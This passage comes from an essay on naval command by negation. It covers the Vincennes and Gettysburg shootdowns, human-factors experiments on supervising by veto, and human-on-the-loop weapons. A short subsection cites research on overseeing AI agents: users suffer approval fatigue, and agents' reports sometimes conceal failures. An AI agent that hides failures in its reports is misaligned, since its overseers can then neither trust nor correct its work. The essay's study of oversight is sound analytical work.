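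Crist was harsher about Lustig. He thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and that a glance at the console would have shown it was false. He also administratively censured an officer, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation, according to the documents published with Fogarty's report.

Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 identification, the crew would have faced an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew toward them during a battle and ignored their warnings. This argument shifts blame from Rogers to the system around him, because an airliner on a normal flight could meet all of those criteria. It also conflicts with Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers.

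The Iranian government maintained that the United States had provoked its forces and then recklessly shot down the aircraft, according to doc.surf's *iran air flight 655*. Fogarty found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight with the gunboats. The rules of engagement allowed this in pursuit of a force that still posed an imminent threat, but critics dispute, among other things, whether the gunboats still posed one.

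The investigation was also not fully independent. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and his commander, Crist, had appointed him to examine a task force under Central Command. This is a reason to be cautious about Fogarty's opinions on whether senior officers had acted well, but it does not discredit the data tapes, which contradicted the crew's story in detail.

One of those opinions was that Less had been right to concur, given what he had been told and his confidence in Rogers and Aegis. That is a fair defense of Less, but his confidence in the ship also gave him less reason to question its report. He could have asked for the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, or asked the crew of the Sides what they saw. They might have told him that the aircraft was climbing and using a code that airliners use. An F-14 could have done both, so he would still have had to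 decide whether that was enough to stop the shot.

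## The 2024 Gettysburg shootdown and the order to stop that was not given

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for antiship cruise missiles fired from Yemen by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had been attacking ships in the area for about a year.

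The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was the air and missile defense commander of the Truman's strike group. Aboard the carrier, the battle watch captain ran the watch on the admiral's staff and could stop an engagement on the admiral's behalf. In 1988 Less had only the Vincennes' reports about the Iranian airliner. The Truman's staff had its own evidence that the Gettysburg was shooting at friendly aircraft, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order the cruiser to stop.

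Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the 152-page investigation. The Navy released a redacted version on 4 December 2025, with a short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

### Seven days together out of 45

The Truman group deployed in September 2024, but the carrier and the cruiser spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, according to Air Force Times. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before it fired on the jets. The Truman had arrived seven to ten days before the shootdown, depending on the account.

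The cruiser's crew and the admiral's staff therefore had little practice working together. One strike group official told investigators that the ships should have sailed together for longer than two days to find out what did not work and try something else. Instead they finished each exercise and moved on to the next. A staff that works with a warfare commander every day learns what his reports normally sound like and can more easily notice an unusual one.

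On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan them, even though Hodges was responsible for the group's air defense. He had not fully approved the air wing's air-defense briefing, and some of the units involved never received it.

The Houthis retaliated with drones and antiship missiles sooner than the group expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Hodges told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. The change put friendly jets near incoming drones and missiles, in roles the original plan had not given them.

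### Two missiles and almost five minutes

The times in the table come from Air Force Times and appear to be in Zulu (Greenwich) time. Local time was three hours ahead, which puts the first launch at about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December. Other accounts put the shootdown shortly before 2 a.m. or around 3 a.m.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The group launches its strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
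| 11:25 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires its first missile, and the staff gets the first report of an engagement |
| 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires its second missile |
| Just before 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain has still not ordered the cruiser to stop |

The jet that the Gettysburg hit was serving as a tanker and had just refueled the second jet. The tanker's crew had also been looking for a Houthi drone, so when they saw the cruiser launch a missile, they thought it was aimed at the drone. The missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them, and they ejected just before it struck.

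The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot switched on the afterburners to try to get past the missile, and told his weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, shaking it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators thought this crew would also have been justified in ejecting.

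The first sign of trouble aboard the carrier came at 11:25, when the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, where the cruiser's crew had identified an enemy cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice net, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread in the following minutes, but the investigators found that the battle watch captain "did not negate an engagement" for almost five minutes, or order the cruiser to break engage, hold fire or cease fire.

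The doctrine itself uses the term "negate." The investigators expected the staff to exercise its veto and treated its silence as a failure to use it.

### What an order could still have changed

Once the first missile was in the air, the staff had almost no chance of saving the tanker. Ward Carroll, a retired Navy commander, placed the tanker about five miles from the cruiser in a reconstruction he gave to The New York Sun (2025) before the Navy had released any findings. At the average interceptor speed of 900 meters per second assumed earlier, a missile would cover that distance in about 10 seconds. The real flight was probably longer because the missile climbed before it turned, but even 20 seconds would be very short.

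In that time someone on the staff would have had to realize that the target was friendly and order "hold fire", the command to destroy a missile in flight. The cruiser's crew would then have had to hear and carry out the order. AVweb's *Super Hornet Pilot Recounts Friendly Fire Incident* quotes the pilot describing the missile correcting its course toward him, so it was still steering, and a crew ready to destroy it might have done so. But the staff's first recorded warning came in the same minute as the launch, so a realistic chance of saving the tanker required someone to object before the cruiser fired.

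Unlike the first jet, the second was one the staff could have saved by preventing a launch. The two missiles left the cruiser about a minute apart. If the battle watch captain had given the order within 30 seconds of the first launch, the crew would probably have had time to hear it and hold back the second missile. Investigators found that the admiral himself should have stepped in and stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

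The strength of this criticism depends partly on when the call "Stop shooting at us" came. Business Insider reported that the tanker's crew ejected without a word and that the second jet's crew made several mayday calls. If the call came from the second jet, the missile was probably already chasing it, and only "hold fire" could have helped. In that case, the staff would have had to act earlier, on the lawyer's observation and whatever else it knew.

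The Washington Times (2025) reported that the second missile deactivated before impact. Someone aboard the Gettysburg may have commanded it to, or it may have shut itself down after losing the target. The aircrew saw it explode in the water after it passed them. The battle watch captain had not ordered anyone to disable the missile, so if anyone did, it was the cruiser's crew, without the staff's help.

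The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but, fortunately for the staff, held fire on their own. Most of the five minutes came after the second launch, when the staff could still have protected this jet and any others waiting to land by ordering the cruiser to stop.

One reason to hesitate was that the group had been under attack that night, and a general cease-fire would have stopped its main air-defense ship from firing. An order to stop engaging one track would have been less risky, but there was confusion about what the Gettysburg was shooting at, and the battle watch captain may not have known which track to name. Even so, a short general cease-fire would have been a reasonable risk. In the earlier example of a sea-skimming missile, the ship had about 30 seconds to spare before its last useful launch. A 30-second pause could have left the group without time for a second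 shot at a real missile, but it probably would still have had time for the first.

According to TWZ, some people called for the cruiser to cease fire, but the crew ignored or did not hear them. The crew might also have ignored or missed an order from the battle watch captain, but that order would have carried the admiral's authority, which the callers on the crowded net lacked.

### Why the crew took the jets for missiles

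The Gettysburg's crew had several ways to recognize a friendly jet, and that night most of them were working badly or not at all.

When a cruiser launches or lands a helicopter, the crew switches off part of the ship's main radar to protect the aircraft. The Gettysburg was landing its helicopter until shortly before the engagements, so the crew had reduced its radar coverage while the jets were approaching. The radar surveillance plane overhead might have filled the gap, but it was having problems with its own radar. When the cruiser's crew detected the jets again, the jets were close to the ship and the crew had to identify them quickly.

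Each aircraft on the Link 16 network regularly sends out its position and identity, and these messages should have marked the jets as friendly. The network had been going down regularly for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening, but it came back more than two hours before the first launch, so the outage alone does not explain the mistake. Investigators found a separate problem with how the cruiser handled the position messages, which could have hidden the jets even after the network recovered.

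Watchstanders told investigators that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system often displayed out-of-date responses or failed to show responses in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode that only friendly units can answer. At other times it did not match responses to the right tracks. The sailors on watch during the shootdown did not know that the system was malfunctioning. Investigators blamed this on distractions in the combat information center and on the sailors' "expectation and false belief" that both Link 16 and IFF were working.

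That belief made the jets' failure to answer look much more suspicious than it was. As an illustration, suppose a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and a working IFF system gets an answer from 99 of every 100 friendly jets. If the contact does not answer, the chance that it is friendly falls to about 1%. If the system misses half of all friendly jets, that chance is still about 33%. A crew that would be right to fire in the first case should keep checking in the second.

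Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which appeared months before the Navy released its findings. He drew on people who he said understood parts of the event. According to Eyer, the Gettysburg's missile system automatically challenges a target by IFF before firing and prevents the crew from firing at one that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. He believed faulty software had delayed some of these replies, along with Link 16 position messages and reports from the ship's electronic warfare equipment.

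If he is right, the crew's checks were not independent. A contact that fails both IFF and Link 16 looks doubly suspicious, but the same software might cause both failures. Investigators later confirmed problems with both systems. A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had found the IFF fault across its surface ships, not just on cruisers.

Eyer also described two operators who had correctly identified the jet as friendly. One received a valid Mode 5 response from it before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, the crew called it a "vampire", the code word for an incoming antiship missile. The other operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. If he had shouted it across the compartment, Hodges might not have fired.

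Observers on the Gettysburg also believed, mistakenly, that the carrier had recovered all of its aircraft, so they had little reason to wonder whether a fast contact heading for the carrier was friendly. The displays showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and some of the messages between the ships and the returning aircraft had gone unacknowledged.

### What the captain could know and what the staff knew

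Hodges knew that the plan had changed and that jets had moved to air defense. He could also have found out that his ship's identification equipment was unreliable, because it had been failing for weeks. The investigators concluded that he was able to understand and reduce the risk from both the faulty equipment and his watch team's lack of proficiency. Someone in his CIC may have known that the jet was friendly, if Eyer is right, but Hodges did not get that information in a form he could use.

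Hodges could not have known about the software fault, because nobody had told him. Eyer wrote that the Navy's engineers knew of several faults in the program when they delivered it and did not tell the ship. That would explain why an operator trusted a blank display, but the crew had seen enough breakdowns to be suspicious even without knowing the cause.

The staff was better placed to know where the jets were, because they were returning to the staff's own ship. Eyer wrote that people aboard the carrier had known all along that the tanker was friendly and that one of them had said so on the air-defense net. She did not repeat it often or forcefully enough to get through. The lawyer also saw the friendly symbols at 11:25. None of this depended on the Gettysburg's identification of the jets.

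It is less clear what the staff knew about the cruiser's equipment. Air Force Times reported that the strike group had done essentially nothing about the repeated IFF failures, which suggests that somebody on the staff had heard of them, but TWZ reported that word of the failures had not been properly passed up the chain of command. Eyer wrote that the crew had not reported the loss of another system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. He thought this system would have identified the jet independently of the others.

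Both accounts may be true if the staff knew about the individual breakdowns but nobody had considered their combined effect. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the investigation as fleet commander, took some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He thought a more accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude" and better backup. If the staff had known that the cruiser often could not recognize friendly jets, it could have asked Hodges to check with the carrier before firing at anything on a landing approach.

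### Forceful backup

The Navy expects sailors who see a mistake to keep speaking up until someone deals with it, a practice it calls "forceful backup". Anyone can provide it, including an operator or a lawyer with no authority over the ship's weapons. A commander may depend on it to learn that a veto is needed.

Investigators found that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose, but did not provide the backup they had trained for and the Navy had certified them to give. The investigators linked this failure to poor cohesion among the warfare commanders and the staff, which had made communication informal and ineffective.

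The quoted finding criticizes everyone on watch, including the admiral's staff, for a lack of forceful backup. The press release from U.S. Fleet Forces Command mentions that lack only "on the cruiser" and, separately, a lack of cohesion across the strike group. A reader of the release alone might conclude that the Gettysburg's crew had failed to speak up, while the rest of the group had only worked together badly.

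The distinction matters because the admiral's staff had more authority than the cruiser's operators. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that superiors are obliged to override a subordinate's orders that may be wrong or dangerous. On this view, command by negation gives the admiral a duty to intervene as well as a right. Eyer asked why neither the admiral nor the battle watch captain had used this power, since doing so required only a word.

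The public findings do not explain why the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. He may have doubted the first warnings, assumed that the cruiser had heard them too, or been reluctant to interrupt the air defense commander in what still looked like an attack. Investigators said that physiological and psychological factors might have impaired the people on watch in the Gettysburg's combat information center. It was half past two in the morning after hours of fighting, so tiredness and stress may have affected the staff as well.

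### The case against the captain and the case for him

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. They judged the decision against all the information he had, including "multiple data points," as quoted in The Washington Times, showing that the jets were friendly. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his CIC team could not help him regain it.

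This standard was stricter than the one Fogarty had used for the captain of the Vincennes in 1988. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what he believed, even though the ship's computers held better data. Hakimzadeh's team judged Hodges partly on information he had failed to obtain. Their standard makes more sense for judging how well a captain runs his ship, because he is responsible for making sure that the important facts reach him. It is less useful for judging what a careful officer would have done in his position, with a report of an incoming missile and seconds to decide.

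Eyer made the best public case for Hodges. The strike group had been shooting down drones and cruise missiles in the hour before the engagement. He wrote that under the air-defense warning in force, ships were supposed to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. A captain who hesitated over a real missile could have lost the carrier. Eyer also warned that the Navy had a habit of blaming one "sacrificial captain" to avoid harder questions about equipment and training.

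But Eyer went too far when he called the engagement inevitable because of the software. He had already said that the crew might have prevented it by following their own procedures, and identified two operators who could have stopped it by speaking up. The software faults help explain the first mistake, but they do less to excuse the shot at the second jet, because by then the missile had hit the first one and there was a warning on the radio.

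Eyer was more persuasive about training. He wrote that the Gettysburg had completed its pre-deployment training at a level the Navy would once have failed, and that the Navy had certified it anyway because cruisers were scarce. His sources were anonymous, but investigators also found weak proficiency aboard the ship and too little training with the rest of the group. A senior official told Breaking Defense that fleet commanders do not certify units to deploy unless they have the people, training and equipment they need. If the Gettysburg met that standard, the standard was too low to show whether the crew could identify their own group's aircraft in a fight.

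### What the Navy withheld and what it changed

The Navy released four reports that day on mishaps during the Truman's deployment, and it redacted the one on the Gettysburg most heavily. It removed the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. A senior official told reporters he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world". He said everyone from the top commanders up to himself had reviewed the disciplinary actions and found them appropriate. The public therefore cannot tell whether the Navy held the battle watch captain or the admiral responsible for failing to stop the cruiser from firing.

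The reason Hodges left the ship in January 2025 is uncertain. Several outlets reported that the Navy had "relieved" him, but Navy officers also use that word for an ordinary change of command. The Washington Times reported that he had completed a standard two-year tour. Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired Hodges for cause, though he expected the shootdown to end Hodges' career.

Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Navy had opened two reviews soon after the incident, in addition to the command investigation. One examined the forces deployed with the strike group. In the other, the Navy's safety center sought lessons for preventing accidents.

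The clearest remedy was to fix Aegis. Officials told TWZ that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the system, including the IFF fault, and that the work was still under way. The fixes should reduce how often crews mistake friendly jets for enemies on every ship with the same software.

The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under the center that develops tactics for its surface ships. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the investigation to dozens of units and commands so they could change their own practices. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to bring the lessons of such mishaps into future training. The officials described these measures only in general terms, so it is unclear whether staff officers now practice stopping a warfare commander's shot, or how quickly the Navy expects them to do it.

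Admiral Caudle's 2026 proposal ties a commander's freedom to demonstrated competence. Applied strictly, it might have led the group's admiral to supervise the Gettysburg more closely, because the ship had spent so little time with the group. But closer supervision would have helped only if the battle watch captain had been ready to give an order when the warnings came.

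## What experiments show about people who supervise by veto

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two ways of supervising an automatic system. Under **management by consent**, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under **management by exception**, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Command by negation closely resembles management by exception, but the subordinate is an officer instead of a machine.

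The most relevant experiments date from 1999 to 2005 and used software that is primitive by current standards, but people have changed less than software has. The participants could miss a mistake, see it too late or doubt that they should interfere. Any of these could also explain why, in almost five minutes, the Truman's staff did not order the Gettysburg to stop.

### The scale of automation

Management by exception dates back to at least 1911, when the engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to read only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked anything unusually good or bad. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic controllers, describes how engineers applied the idea to machines in the mid-1970s and gave the assistant's job to a computer.

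In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and W. L. Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea machines. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The table gives four levels from the middle of the scale, with naval analogies.

| Level | What the machine does | Naval analogy |
|---|---|---|
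| 4 | Suggests one action | A watch officer recommends a shot to the captain |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | A captain asks permission to leave his station |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The AMDC reports that he will fire, and leaves time for an objection |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A ship fires in self-defense and reports it afterward |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, management by consent is level 5 and management by exception is level 6. They designed the scale for computers, but Dekker and Woods print it with "subordinate" in place of "computer", and it fits officers fairly well.

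Command by negation can be level 6 or level 7, depending on the threat. An admiral who has 11 minutes to stop a shot at a bomber is at level 6. If the AMDC fires at a sea-skimming missile as soon as he finishes his report, the admiral is effectively at level 7. Experiments on management by exception therefore test the easier case, in which the supervisor has some time to object.

### Consent and exception compared

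In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception. Consent produced the best performance and the best **situation awareness**, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Ruff and other colleagues found no such difference in a second study in 2004, according to Cummings and Mitchell in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Cummings and Mitchell objected that both studies applied one level of automation to the whole job, so the results could not show whether people needed help with flying the drones, navigating them or using their weapons.

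They ran their own experiment at MIT, in which the drones always flew themselves and only the help with schedules and weapons varied. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment more fully. The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel, with an average age of 26. After about two hours of training, each supervised four armed drones attacking enemy air defenses in two half-hour sessions.

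Three people used each of four versions of the software. One version listed the schedule in a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and suggested which attacks to delay. In these three versions, the person armed and fired the weapons. The fourth version armed and fired them automatically after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

During the sessions, headquarters canceled some targets by chat message. The automatic version fired whenever a drone was armed, had reached its assigned target and was inside its time window. The person therefore had to work out which drone each message affected and stop its attack.

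The people with a veto did well on most measures. They had the best understanding of current events, and their drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the people who received warnings and suggestions, but not significantly higher than those with the table or the plain timeline.

The results for canceled targets are harder to interpret. According to the summary of the 2005 report, management by exception led to more strikes on wrong targets. Cummings and Mitchell attributed this to **automation bias**, the tendency to accept what a computer does without looking for evidence against it, and warned that management by exception might be unsuitable for releasing weapons.

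The data do not support a conclusion that strong. The 12 people hit only eight wrong targets between them. If the four versions had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large about 88% of the time. The people who used the table and fired every weapon by hand also did about as badly as those with a veto. They had no automatic firing to defer to, so something else, such as missing the message, must explain their mistakes. The same thing could explain some of the veto group's mistakes.

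The experiment also did not compare management by exception with true management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell considered the version with suggestions the closest to consent, and it produced the worst scores, but it never asked permission to fire. It highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and people wasted time rearranging the schedule to avoid problems that might never have happened. The poor scores came from a fault in this one planning aid, so they do not show that asking permission works worse than a veto.

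### Approving a bad plan

Consent also has problems. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents each. Air traffic controllers sent them clearances, or instructions about where and how to fly, and the aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry them out. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance set incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a sound clearance incorrectly.

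The pilots could refuse, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the flawed plan go ahead. They did worst when the automation was at fault, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed the system's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty predicting its actions.

These qualified airline-type pilots still allowed actions they should have stopped, even though the machine waited for their answer. In 1988, Rear Admiral Less similarly agreed to a plan whose error he could not see. Making the subordinate wait gives the supervisor a chance to think but does not supply the facts he is missing.

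Consent still has one advantage, because an action doesn't go ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas under exception he has to step in to stop it. Suppose a subordinate proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are mistakes. The supervisor looks at 80% of the actions in time, recognizes 70% of the mistakes he looks at and never rejects a correct action. He rejects 28 mistakes under either arrangement. The other 22 all go ahead under exception, but only 12 do under consent, because the 10 he didn't look at in time are still waiting for his approval.

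Consent also leaves 190 of the 950 correct actions waiting for approval. This may be acceptable for changes to a flight plan, but a strike group that leaves a fifth of its correct shots waiting will probably lose ships. Consent also loses its advantage if the supervisor gets into the habit of approving proposals he has not read, because it then lets through the same 22 mistakes as exception.

### Workload, time pressure and reliability

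Workload had a much clearer effect in the MIT experiment than the choice of software. Each person faced seven unexpected events in the easy session and 13 in the hard one, where two or three sometimes arrived within a minute. Together, they hit one wrong target in the easy sessions and seven in the hard ones. Each person nominally had two chances to make this error in the easy session and three in the hard one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%. Overall scores and situation awareness also fell.

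Overloaded people coped in different ways. One man concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once and missed six. He also left one drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed, and sent another through a threat area. Two cases are weak evidence, but they give some support to Doerr's advice that the senior commander monitor selectively, even though this leaves some subordinates unsupervised at times.

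A drone could lose time while the person gave it instructions, while it queued behind another drone, or because the person did not realize it needed anything. This lack of awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easy sessions and 72% in the hard ones. People whose drones waited longer for this reason scored much lower (the correlation was −0.89).

More automation would not necessarily solve this problem. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* used a computer model to estimate how many drones one person could supervise. Under management by exception, the estimate fell by 36% when the model accounted for lost situation awareness. If a person could theoretically handle 11 drones, they could realistically handle about seven. The same may be true of an admiral with five warfare commanders. Delegation saves him the time of giving orders, but he still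 has to work out which commander needs his attention.

Mitchell and colleagues measured spare mental capacity by how quickly people answered chat messages. People with a veto took about as long to answer as those who did everything by hand, probably because they had to work harder to keep up with events they were not controlling. An admiral may therefore not have attention to spare even when his subordinates are doing the work.

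Time pressure made the airline pilots miss more conflicts, which is a serious problem for a naval veto.

There is less evidence on reliability. The MIT experiment did not test what people do when the software itself often fails. Its automatic firing followed the rules, and the mistakes came from orders that had changed. This resembles an AMDC who competently carries out a plan without knowing that the admiral has moved friendly jets into the area.

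Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, presumably because they assumed that the controllers' instructions made sense. Low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. Those pilots may have been suspicious but not known where to look. If so, an admiral's staff who are told that a cruiser's equipment is unreliable also need to know which reports to doubt and how to check them.

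### Why people miss mistakes

Automating a task changes the kind of mistake people make. Olson (2001) explained in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots make fewer wrong control movements once the automation is flying, but more often fail to act when they should. He cited basic psychological research and flight simulator studies in which people monitored poorly and often missed critical events.

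Supervising by veto is harder when errors are rare. Someone who checks 500 reports and finds nothing wrong has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and every careful check takes time from other work. Checking less closely usually does no harm until the subordinate makes a mistake, and by then the supervisor may be out of practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

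People also tend to look for what they expect. Olson described pilots who no longer scanned all their instruments and instead checked particular readings to confirm that the automation was doing what they had asked. These checks catch a failure to carry out the request, but not an extra action. For example, changing the landing runway in some flight computers also deletes the altitude limits the crew has entered. Pilots often do not notice because they have no reason to check.

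An admiral's staff may have the same blind spot. If the staff expects a missile attack and the AMDC reports a missile, the report fits their expectation, so they are unlikely to ask whether one of the carrier's own jets is in the same place.

People may miss an error even when the right information is on their display. In one simulator study that Olson cited, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Lustig also had the correct altitude in front of him in 1988.

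Some supervisors notice that something is wrong but do not know how to stop it. In April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected a mode for abandoning the landing. The pilots tried to continue the descent while the autopilot was commanding a climb. They could not tell why the aircraft was not responding as they intended, and in that design at the time, pushing on the controls did not override the autopilot. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots needed to know that they had to disconnect the autopilot, just as an admiral needs to know which order will destroy a missile already in flight.

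### Deciding when to step in

In most of these experiments the supervisor had a definite mistake to catch, but real supervisors often have to decide whether there is a mistake at all. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in the 1990s, when aviation authorities were considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and air traffic controllers would step in only when necessary. Free flight is closer to naval command than supervising drones is, because the subordinates are skilled people who see their own situation better than the supervisor does.

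An airline pilot, a flight dispatcher and four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years of experience read the proposed rules and worked through imaginary incidents on static radar pictures. In one, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic reported that it was starting to climb, then lost its radio and altitude reporting, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

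One controller wanted to take control of every incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart, but the others predicted "a mad scramble". Another proposed that all pilots announce their intentions before acting, which is very close to the reporting rule under command by negation. A colleague objected that he would be too busy with the emergency to listen. They considered taking control of only the leading aircraft, but those behind might then fly into the leaders. They could not send a useful warning either, because they did not know what the silent aircraft would do, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

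Dekker and Woods said that choosing when to step in is a double bind. A supervisor who steps in early has little evidence to justify taking back authority, and he may have to restrict many people because he does not know who will be affected. If he waits until he is sure, he may have to take over a crisis already well under way, with little time to fix it.

They also distinguished whether something unusual is happening from whether the subordinate is handling it badly. An incoming missile is unusual, but the admiral has a reason to intervene only if he thinks the AMDC is responding wrongly, which is much harder to judge from a display. If an alarm sounded whenever a ship prepared to fire, the staff would know that a shot was coming but not whether it was a mistake.

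Experience may not resolve the dilemma. After a near miss, supervisors tend to intervene earlier. If no accident follows, they cannot tell whether they prevented one or interfered for no reason. They may go back to intervening later, until the next near miss.

Dekker and Woods suggested that machines keep the supervisor informed about how hard they are working to keep things under control, instead of sounding an alarm once they have failed. It would also help if officers did this, for example if a cruiser's captain reported that his crew was having trouble identifying friendly aircraft.

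The exercise had no hard time limit, involved only six people and tested rules that no controller had ever used. Dekker and Woods presented it as exploratory, and it gives no estimate of how often supervisors would make the wrong decision. It shows how experts reasoned when they had time to talk, whereas an admiral with 20 seconds to decide faces the same dilemma with no time for discussion.

### People overseeing AI agents

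The same questions have come up again with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little direction. Many of them ask the user to approve certain steps, which is management by consent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is often ineffective because users see so many requests that they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. In practice, they are then supervising by exception, since they intervene only if they happen to notice something.

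Expertise gives only partial protection. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Agents also work faster than a person can read, and their reports sometimes conceal failures. A naval staff that gets its information from a busy ship by voice radio would recognize both problems.

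The most worrying claim in this position paper is that overseeing AI makes people worse at it. People who hand over a task for long enough lose the skills needed to recognize when it is going wrong, and beginners may never acquire them. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important decisions, regular rotation of the people on watch, and training in recognizing fatigue. It reviews other people's research rather than reporting a new experiment, and some of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts. It supports the older findings on automation but does not measure how many mistakes people miss.

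### How far the results apply to an admiral's staff

None of these experiments gave a naval staff a veto over a human warfare commander. The MIT participants had two hours of training, worked alone and risked only points and a $50 prize. An admiral's staff has had years of training, includes several people who can notice different things, and knows that a wrong decision could kill someone. It should understand an air battle better than a student would.

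In other ways the staff has a harder job. The MIT participants could expect two or three canceled targets in half an hour, whereas a staff may go through a deployment without seeing its AMDC shoot at a friendly aircraft. The participants could also veto the software without offending anyone. Overruling a cruiser captain means telling an experienced officer, over a radio net that others can hear, that he is about to make a terrible mistake. A junior watch officer may want more proof before doing that than before pressing a cancel button.

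The watch in the Truman group showed that a team does not always solve the problem. Dekker and Woods had warned that in air traffic control, different people might each have part of the information needed to resolve an emergency but fail to combine it in time.

The exact numbers from the drone experiments therefore do not apply to a naval staff, and neither does the ranking of consent and exception, which the studies did not settle. The effects of workload and time pressure are more likely to apply, because they appeared among both students and professional pilots, and a staff under missile attack has a heavier workload and less time. The pilots' failure to detect flawed plans is also relevant, because it occurred despite their training and experience when the system gave them poor feedback.

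In a simulator, the Navy could have an air and missile defense commander (AMDC) occasionally target a friendly aircraft and record how long the staff takes to stop him. The mistakes would have to be rare enough that the staff did not come to expect them, so a realistic test would take many hours of uneventful watches.

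## Whether the doctrine supports human-on-the-loop control of weapons

If a warship's captain has allowed automatic engagement, the ship's Aegis combat system selects a target and fires a missile at it unless someone on watch intervenes. Engineers and officials call this having a **human on the loop**. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon waits for a person's approval before firing.

Command by negation looks like a precedent for human-on-the-loop control of weapons. For about forty years the Navy has let a captain fire unless the admiral objects, and it still considers the admiral in command. If a veto is enough to keep an officer in command of another officer, it might seem enough to keep a sailor in control of a machine.

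### Two vetoes on an Aegis ship

The crew chooses how much of an engagement to leave to Aegis. In a human-fired engagement, the system tracks the target and a person fires, as when Captain Rogers turned the firing key aboard the Vincennes in 1988. In semi-automated operation, the system carries out some steps and the crew does the rest. In fully automated operation, the system continues to launch unless someone intervenes.

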